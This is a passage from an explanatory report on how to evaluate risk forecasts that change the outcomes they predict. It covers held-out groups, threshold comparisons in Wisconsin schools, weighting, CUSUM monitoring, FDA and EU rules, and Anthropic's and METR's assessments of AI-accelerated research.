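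After introducing a model, a hospital can keep a held-out group, a random share of patients whom doctors still treat without the score. A held-out group would have shown the radiotherapy centre what it missed by retraining the model. Suppose the centre sees 500 patients with fast-growing tumours, follows the model for 400 of them and treats the other 100 as before.

| Patients with fast-growing tumours | Number | Forecast survival after retraining | Actual survival |
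|---|---|---|---|
| Managed with the model | 400 | 20% | 80 patients (20%) |
| Held out | 100 | 20% | 40 patients (40%) |

The retrained model is perfectly calibrated in the first row and wrong by half in the second. By the sample-size standard used earlier, about 36 held-out patients would be enough to detect the error, but only if the centre analyses the two rows separately. If it pooled them, survival would be 24%, and a model retrained on the combined records would also forecast 24%, which would hide the error.

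The comparison works only if doctors treat the held-out patients as they did before. A doctor who has learned from the model that fast-growing tumours mean a poor outlook may also stop offering radiotherapy to held-out patients with such tumours. Assigning whole clinics to the held-out group reduces this risk but makes the estimate less precise.

### The ethics of withholding a forecast

Held-out patients receive the care that everyone received before the forecast was introduced, and nobody knows whether they are worse off until somebody has tested the forecast. At the radiotherapy centre, they were twice as likely to survive. The objection to withholding a forecast becomes much stronger once a trial has shown a benefit. If displaying a forecast prevents one death for every 250 patients, a hospital group that treats 60,000 patients a year and withholds it for a tenth of them would have 24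 avoidable deaths a year in the held-out group.

However, if the display has stopped working or begun to do harm, holding out those 6,000 patients lets the group find out and protect the other 54,000. The group could limit the harm by holding patients out for only one year. At the death rates in the trial by Rossetti and colleagues, about 57 of the 6,000 would die instead of 33, a large enough difference to confirm the benefit and end the comparison. A stepped-wedge trial avoids holding anyone out permanently, but once every ward has switched, the hospital has no comparison group left.

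If researchers can see scores that are hidden from the staff, they may notice a very high score for a patient the staff think is stable. They can hardly ignore it, but warning the staff spoils the comparison. One solution is for nobody to look at the scores until the patients' outcomes are known, while an independent committee checks for harm. Spangler and colleagues had such a committee and limited their trial to patients whom a nurse had already judged to be low priority. The ethics board allowed them to enrol patients without asking first, and patients could withdraw afterwards.

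Testing forecasts after cardiac arrest by random assignment would mean continuing life support against some families' wishes, so researchers instead compared patients in countries with different practices.

### Comparing people on either side of a threshold

A threshold can create a comparison group without anyone planning one. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System gave schools a forecast of each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time and labelled each student as low, moderate or high risk. The state recommended that schools help high-risk students first but did not require it.

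*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) first checked forecasts of on-time graduation for about 215,000 students. The forecasts ranked students well, with an AUC of 0.80. Almost 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. But the forecasts consistently understated the chance of graduating. This would happen if the warnings prompted schools to help the right students, but also if the model was badly calibrated and nobody used it.

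To separate these explanations, the researchers used the way the system assigned its labels. The system added a margin of about three percentage points to each forecast and labelled the student high-risk if the result was below 78.5%. A student with a forecast of 75.4% was therefore high-risk, and one with 75.6% was moderate-risk. Two such students are practically identical apart from the label, so if the label brings effective help, the graduation rate should jump at the threshold. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, assumes that nothing else affecting graduation changes at the threshold. Unlike most methods without random assignment, it doesn't require researchers to measure every difference between students.

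The drawback is that this method uses only people near the threshold. Of the 215,000 students, 1,888 were close enough for the comparison between moderate and high risk. The high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.0 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have done nothing or helped a great deal. An increase of 4.8 points would about equal the gap between a school with below-average graduation rates and one near the top of the state. The researchers would have needed about four times as many students near the threshold to detect an effect of that size reliably.

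The study therefore does not show whether ten years of fairly accurate forecasts helped anyone. More data on students alone would not fully explain the result because, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), nobody systematically recorded how schools responded to the forecasts. If the label had no effect, researchers can't tell whether schools ignored it or gave help that didn't work.

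Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 schools with about 38,000 students. After a year, schools with a system had slightly less chronic absence, but no fewer suspensions or low grades. Perdomo and colleagues also calculate that Wisconsin could have directed help as effectively with school and district data as with a forecast for each student. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, so the state could locate many of the students at risk without individual forecasts.

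### Forecasting the outcome of a named treatment

When there is no random assignment or usable threshold, researchers can change what the model forecasts. An ordinary model estimates E[Y | X], the average outcome Y for people with characteristics X under whatever treatment policy produced the records. Prediction under intervention instead estimates

E[Y under treatment a | X]

which is the average outcome if everyone with those characteristics received treatment a. For fast-growing tumours, a model of this kind would forecast 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Both figures would remain correct after the centre changed its policy, and a doctor could see what she would be giving up by withholding treatment.

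*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a model that forecasts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the forecast, the doctor either books a follow-up appointment or doesn't. Evaluators see each patient's outcome under only one of these options, so they have to use other patients to estimate what would have happened under the alternative.

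Suppose a model gives 200 patients the same score. Half of them are frail. The model doesn't take frailty into account, but the doctors recorded it, and they book appointments for most of the frail patients.

| Patients | Number | Readmitted | Chance of this decision | Weight | Readmitted after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, no appointment | 80 | 8 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 10 |
| Robust, appointment | 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 5 |
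| Frail, no appointment | 20 | 8 | 0.2 | 5 | 40 |
| Frail, appointment | 80 | 16 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 20 |

Of the 100 patients with an appointment, 17 were readmitted, compared with 16 of the 100 without one. These counts understate the benefit of appointments because most of the patients who had them were frail. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by weighting each patient by one divided by the probability of the decision she received. Only one frail patient in five went without an appointment, so each of them counts as five frail patients. After weighting, each group represents all 200 patients. Without appointments, 50 of the 200 would be readmitted (25%), and with appointments, 25 would (12.5%), so appointments halve the risk.

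The earlier correction for verification bias used the same reasoning, with 40 biopsied people representing 400 with normal scans. Feng and colleagues describe verification bias as one of the earliest known cases of a test affecting the data used to judge it. So people evaluating diagnoses faced a version of this problem long before machine learning.

The calculation assumes no unmeasured confounding, which means that among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those who received a treatment and those who didn't would have had the same outcomes under the same decision. Suppose the 20 frail patients without appointments had unrecorded help from relatives at home. The share of all frail patients who would return without an appointment might then be 50%, instead of the 40% seen among those 20. In that case, the true figure for the whole group would be 30%, not 25%, and the records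 wouldn't show the error.

Every kind of patient must also have some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors booked an appointment for every frail patient, the third row would be empty, and weighting could not make up for the missing patients. Feng and colleagues warn that such gaps are more likely when the model is accurate. Retraining at the radiotherapy centre is an extreme case, because the new records contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours.

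Zugna and colleagues tested whether a prostate cancer model would still work if no man had surgery. The simplest test is to look only at the 408 men who didn't have surgery, and the model underestimated their risk of metastases. But these men differed from the men who had surgery in ways that also affected their risk, so the researchers used the g-formula, an alternative to weighting. They estimated how each month's chance of metastasis or death depended on surgery and on the men's characteristics, then simulated five years for about 7,000 men as if none had surgery.

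One of their results casts doubt on the assumption of no unmeasured confounding. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and social deprivation, men who had surgery died of causes other than prostate cancer at 39% of the rate of men who didn't. For metastases, the figure was 64%, a smaller apparent effect that was compatible with no effect. Removing a prostate is unlikely to prevent most deaths from heart disease or accidents, so surgeons probably did choose men who were fitter in ways the data didn't record. Researchers can check for implausible benefits like this one, but finding none doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

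Balcarcel and colleagues recommend building these models from randomised trials where possible, since random assignment makes the assumption true by design. But few trials are large enough to show how a treatment's effect varies between many kinds of patient.

### Monitoring a forecast that people act on

Once a model is in use, its owner has to decide which patients to count when checking its accuracy. If it forecasts what will happen without extra treatment, only patients who went without that treatment can show directly whether the forecast was right. But these patients are not typical. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk and another 1,000 a 60% risk, and flags the second group. If nobody were treated, 100 unflagged patients would have the outcome and 400 flagged patients would not, an error rate of 25%. If doctors treat half of the flagged patients, the error rate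 among untreated patients is 20%. If they treat 90%, it is 13%. The model appears to improve as doctors trust it more, although its forecasts haven't changed.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that tracking calibration at each score can avoid this problem. In the example, 60% of untreated patients with a 60% forecast have the event, no matter how many of the others are treated. The method works if doctors choose whom to treat using only the forecast and other recorded information. It also works if they have unrecorded reasons that bias the result, as long as the bias stays constant. If untreated patients with a 30% forecast have always had the event 25% of the time, a rise to 32% is still a sign of trouble. In either case, the hospital must keep the outcomes it uses for monitoring separate from those it uses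 to retrain the model.

The hospital can monitor the forecasts with a running total, known as a CUSUM chart. For each untreated patient, the hospital adds 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then subtracts the forecast risk and a small tolerance. If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. If the total reaches a set limit, an alarm sounds. Suppose the true risk rises to 20 percentage points above the forecast, the tolerance is 0.02 and the limit is 9. Each untreated patient then adds 0.18 on average, so the alarm sounds after about 50 patients.

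The time a hospital needs to observe 50 untreated patients depends on how often doctors act on the forecast. If 20 patients a week get the forecast and doctors treat half of them, it takes five weeks. If doctors treat 95%, it takes almost a year. An error can therefore go unnoticed for longer when doctors rely more on the forecast. Lowering the limit that triggers an alarm gives faster alarms but more false ones.

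Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested their method on a real program that forecasts nausea and vomiting after surgery. The method raised an alarm during the covid-19 pandemic when the model was left unchanged. A continually retrained version stayed well calibrated.

In the 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues compared several methods in simulations of the readmission model. They made the forecasts deteriorate from the 500th patient onwards, sometimes for everyone and sometimes for only part of the population. A chart that ignored the effect of treatment detected the deterioration fastest when it affected the whole population, partly because successful appointments had already made the model look worse, but it was among the slowest in some other cases. Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the most sensitive checked whether the forecasts were too extreme in any of several subgroups. Tracking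 the overall share of correct warnings was slower but easier to explain to staff.

Randomising treatment to monitor forecasts sped up the detection of errors only for the treatment that doctors rarely chose. It slowed detection for the treatment they usually chose, because fewer patients received it. A hospital monitoring forecasts for both treatments therefore has to accept slower warnings about one to get faster warnings about the other.

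As well as accuracy, the hospital should track how often doctors act on the forecast and whether the forecast affects how staff record the outcome. Feng and colleagues point out that emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient because of her earlier high score, which would make the forecast correct by definition.

Above all, the hospital needs to track how patients fare. Feng and colleagues tested methods for measuring whether forecasts are still accurate, and they acknowledge that measuring the effect on patients' outcomes needs a different kind of randomised comparison. At the radiotherapy centre, a chart of untreated patients would never have revealed a problem with the retrained model, because 20% of those with fast-growing tumours survived, as the model had forecast.

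## What rules and safety policies ask of forecasts and diagnoses

The FDA can authorise medical software on evidence that it is accurate, without evidence that patients do better when doctors use it. This applies to forecasts as well as diagnoses, although an accurate forecast can harm patients. Some risk scores never go through FDA review.

### When a risk score counts as a medical device

In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current interpretation of that exclusion. To be excluded, software must not analyse a medical image or signal, and doctors must be able to review the basis of its recommendations for themselves. The agency issued the new interpretation on 6 January 2026 and, according to Chen (2026), replaced it with a revised version on 29 January.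 Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the FDA did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. The agency's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in regulation, but the law firm Covington (2026) found that many of the earlier policies remain.

One of the changes concerns risk scores. Under the previous version, from 2022, software that gave a patient's probability of a specific disease was generally a device. The FDA still hasn't declared all scores exempt, but Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes several examples for which the agency intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it will not enforce the device rules. One is software that estimates the risk of a cardiovascular event from test results, lifestyle and demographic details. The National Law Review mentions another, an estimate of longer-term deaths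 and complications after a lung transplant.

Software that makes urgent forecasts can still fall under the FDA's oversight. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the example of software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours. Because of examples like this, Hardian Health disagrees with readers who concluded that urgent software became exempt when the agency removed most of its general wording about time-critical decisions.

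The FDA treats some forecasts differently from others, but it is strictest with those that are quickest to check. The agency is concerned that a doctor in a hurry may follow the software without thinking. That is a good reason to regulate urgent forecasts, but it doesn't make long-range ones safe to leave unregulated. A doctor with plenty of time can confirm that the software used the right cholesterol level, but she can't tell from one patient's file whether a risk of 12% should have been 8%.

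The FDA does not distinguish between forecasts and diagnoses when software analyses images. Software that analyses a scan itself remains a device, according to DLA Piper (2026), but the FDA will exercise discretion over software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a suggested diagnosis for her to review. Clairity's program, Allix5, needed authorisation because it analyses mammograms, whether or not its output is a forecast. A program that estimated the same five-year risk from a woman's age and family history might not have needed it.

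### Two authorisations for breast cancer software

Clairity sells Allix5 as Clairity Breast. The FDA authorised it through the De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The agency had used the same route in July 2017 to authorise QuantX, a diagnostic program that analyses a suspicious area on a breast MRI scan and gives the radiologist a score to help her judge whether it is malignant.

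| | Allix5 | QuantX |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Forecast | Diagnosis |
| Main study | The software alone, on 77,511 old mammograms | 19 radiologists reading 111 old scans with and without the software |
| Main result | AUC of 0.70 for cancer within five years | Radiologists' average AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.76 |
| What the outcome shows | Whether cancer was present or appeared within five years | Whether the area was malignant at the time of the scan |
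| Test required of this type of software | Compare predicted with observed risk | Show that radiologists perform better with it |

Unlike Clairity, the maker of the diagnostic program had to show that people using its software made better judgements. Neither company had to show that women lived longer or avoided unnecessary treatment.

The difference follows partly from how people use the two programs. AuntMinnie's *Clairity deploys AI for breast cancer risk prediction* says that Clairity Breast is not part of the radiologist's reading of the mammogram. AuntMinnie's *First Clairity Breast cancer risk score given at BIDMC* reports that patients can request the assessment themselves at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which gave the first clinical score. The equivalent of the QuantX study would therefore test whether women and their doctors make better decisions about extra scans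 or preventive drugs when they have the score.

Once the programs are on sale, both manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These reports are better at catching errors in diagnoses than in forecasts. If QuantX gives a tumour a low score, the pathologist can discover the error, and someone can run the software on the same scan again. But a low score from Clairity Breast can be right even if the patient later develops cancer, so individual reports will miss most faults in a forecast. Clairity must also have procedures for telling users how its software currently performs, and this requirement matters more than it would for a diagnostic tool.

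The first authorisation also affects later products, because a De Novo decision creates a new device classification and other companies can then use the authorised device as the point of comparison for their own applications (Pharmacy Times, 2025). If the FDA doesn't require evidence of how the first five-year forecast affects decisions or patients, later competitors are unlikely to volunteer such evidence for their own products.

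### Planned updates and public information

Manufacturers often want to retrain their software after it goes on sale. Since a 2022 change in the law, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans covers all kinds of AI software and has no separate procedure for forecasts.

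A plan that relies on accuracy alone can fail badly for a forecast. The radiotherapy centre's retrained model would pass a test on recent records, because by then no patient with a fast-growing tumour was receiving the treatment that helped. The maker of a diagnostic program doesn't have this problem if independent evidence, such as a biopsy, settles each case. For a forecast that guides treatment, the plan should also specify how the manufacturer will account for treatment, or which patients clinicians will continue to manage without the score.

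Many hospital risk scores come with the electronic health record and have never gone through FDA review. The federal health department introduced a disclosure rule for these scores that took effect in January 2025. It required companies with certified health record software to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied, including how they tested it and who it was meant for. The department's definition of a predictive tool included classifications as well as predictions, so the rule applied equally to a sepsis detector and a sepsis forecast.

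One of the 31 items was a reference to any study of whether using the tool had reduced deaths, illness or time in hospital. Accuracy figures can't show this. A company without such a study could state that the information was not available, so a hospital could learn that nobody had tested the effect on patients, but the rule didn't require anyone to test it. In December 2025, the department proposed removing the disclosures as part of a wider reduction in its requirements.

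### European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation lists prediction and prognosis alongside diagnosis as medical purposes, so software that makes forecasts about a patient's disease can count as a medical device. Under Rule 11 of the regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in risk class IIa. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery, and to class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

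Rule 11 classifies software by the harm a wrong decision could cause, regardless of whether the software describes the present or the future. Software that forecasts recovery after a cardiac arrest would presumably be in class III if doctors used it to decide on life support, as would a program that diagnosed brain death. A forecast of how many beds a hospital needs tomorrow would probably not be a medical device at all. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the regulation, including Rule 11.

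The regulation requires manufacturers to demonstrate a clinical benefit. Its definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes "related to diagnosis", so a correct diagnosis can count even if nobody has measured what happened to the patient afterwards. The definition does not mention forecasts, so their makers have to rely on other parts of it, such as a positive effect on how doctors manage patients. This could in principle lead to stronger evidence. Manufacturers must also continue to collect clinical data after their products are on sale.

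The EU's AI Act distinguishes more clearly between what this report calls forecasts and diagnoses in its rules on crime. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that assess, based solely on profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. It does not prohibit systems that help people assess whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts.

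The Act's reason for banning these crime forecasts is mainly moral. Its preamble refers to the presumption of innocence and states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. Even a perfectly calibrated forecast would be illegal. Crime forecasts are also hard to test, because police who watch a person more closely are more likely to record an offence, which makes the forecast appear correct.

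Systems that combine profiling with other evidence are allowed but count as high-risk, and the requirements for them start later than the ban. One requirement is that developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing the data those systems learn from. This could cover police software that learns from arrests its own forecasts prompted. It would not help with a fixed model whose forecasts change the outcomes used to judge it.

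### Reporting standards

Journals often ask researchers who publish a prediction model to follow reporting standards such as the TRIPOD+AI checklist. Under one item, researchers should describe, if relevant, any treatments that patients received and how the analysis handled them. For the pneumonia models, they would have had to mention that patients with asthma often went straight to intensive care. Readers could then have questioned whether asthma really lowered the risk.

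STARD-AI, a 2025 guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, builds on an earlier version with a similar recommendation, that researchers report the time between the test and the reference standard and any treatment given in between. If a patient takes antibiotics for a week before doctors check whether she had a bacterial infection, the check may come back negative even though the diagnosis was right. This problem is usually smaller for diagnoses than for forecasts because researchers can shorten the interval, whereas a five-year forecast always leaves five years for treatment.

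PROBAST+AI, also from 2025, is for people who judge the quality of other researchers' models by looking for problems in the choice of patients and data, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. This can expose a sepsis model that uses a doctor's order for antibiotics to "predict" what the doctor already suspects. But a model can do well in all four areas and still lead doctors to withhold a treatment that works, because that harm depends on what doctors decide after the study.

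All three standards help readers interpret evidence about a model, but none requires a hospital to run a trial before using the model. Authors can satisfy a reporting checklist by accurately describing a weak study.

### Anthropic's safety threshold

AI companies face a similar choice between evidence about the present and forecasts of the future. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and one of its thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach that threshold. A model could become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress.

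A doubling means that models improve as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. This threshold is much harder to reach than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Developing new methods also takes computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times.

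Anthropic published its decision in documents for its planned stock market listing. On 26 October 2026, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on the models it expected to build and how fast its work was advancing overall, not on the performance of its existing models. On 9 November, it had published an assessment of its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The announcement is a forecast about the company's research, while the assessment is closer to a diagnosis of one model.

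### METR's estimate

Five days before that decision, METR published its own study of whether progress had already accelerated. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

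METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
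| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this to calculate that AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times its historical level.

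Whether progress has already doubled is a question about the present, but it has no clean reference standard. Even after a year of data, the interval in the main analysis includes values above and below 2. Most of the measurements also come from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the result may not carry over to more complicated work. The public can't check the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

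People who know the subject well have reached different conclusions. Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the risk report. Yet Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then. Cotra, who had not worked on METR's study or seen the redacted evidence, concluded in November that they had.

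Employees' impressions don't settle the question either. Anthropic staff informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive, which roughly fits Cotra's calculation. But METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because previous research had shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

### Acting before the outcome is known

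Anthropic has a good reason to take expectations into account. Researchers can benchmark only models they have already built, so by the time the scores show a faster trend, the work that produced it is over. If the company waited for a clear result, its precautions might come too late.

But forecasts in this field have been poor. Less than three months before METR's study, even the most aggressive forecast from the model used by Lifland and colleagues gave less than a 4% chance that AI would have raised the pace to 1.7 times by November 2026. One surprise doesn't prove a 4% forecast wrong, but others were surprised too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. These forecasts all erred towards too little concern, which favours acting early, though the next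 ones could err the other way.

Acting early makes such errors harder to find. Suppose a company receives ten separate warnings, each of a 10% chance of a serious accident. Each precaution costs one unit and always prevents the accident, which would cost 20 units, so precautions are worthwhile whenever the risk is above 5%. If the warnings are right, the company spends 10 units and avoids an average loss of 20. If the true risk is only 1%, it spends 10 units to avoid an average loss of 2. In both cases it records ten warnings and no accidents, so the company can't tell from its own experience whether the precautions were worth the cost.

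In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that the size of AI's risks depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, a single probability of disaster is incomplete, like a survival forecast that doesn't specify the treatment. A developer should state the risk with and without a particular precaution.

Some precautions leave part of the forecast testable. Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. If this monitoring prevents an accident, nobody can confirm that the accident would have happened. But the monitoring shouldn't greatly change how fast the models improve, so the company can still check whether the expected acceleration arrived.

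Slowing development also removes that check. In the same essay, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of Anthropic's next model. If all progress stopped for six weeks in a year that would otherwise have run at twice the normal pace, the measured pace would be about 1.8 times normal, below the threshold. Smaller-scale research is continuing, so the real effect should be smaller. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic likewise expects its figures on AI-led research to shift if companies coordinate on a slower pace. A lower figure after such a slowdown would not show that the original forecast was too high.

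Anthropic could make its forecast easier to judge by recording, before it acts, the pace it expects with and without a slowdown. Its public filing does not specify which future models the forecast covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when, so no later result could clearly contradict the forecast. But METR had access to Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics. If Anthropic also shares the actual metrics once that model exists, METR can compare the two, even if the public never sees either.
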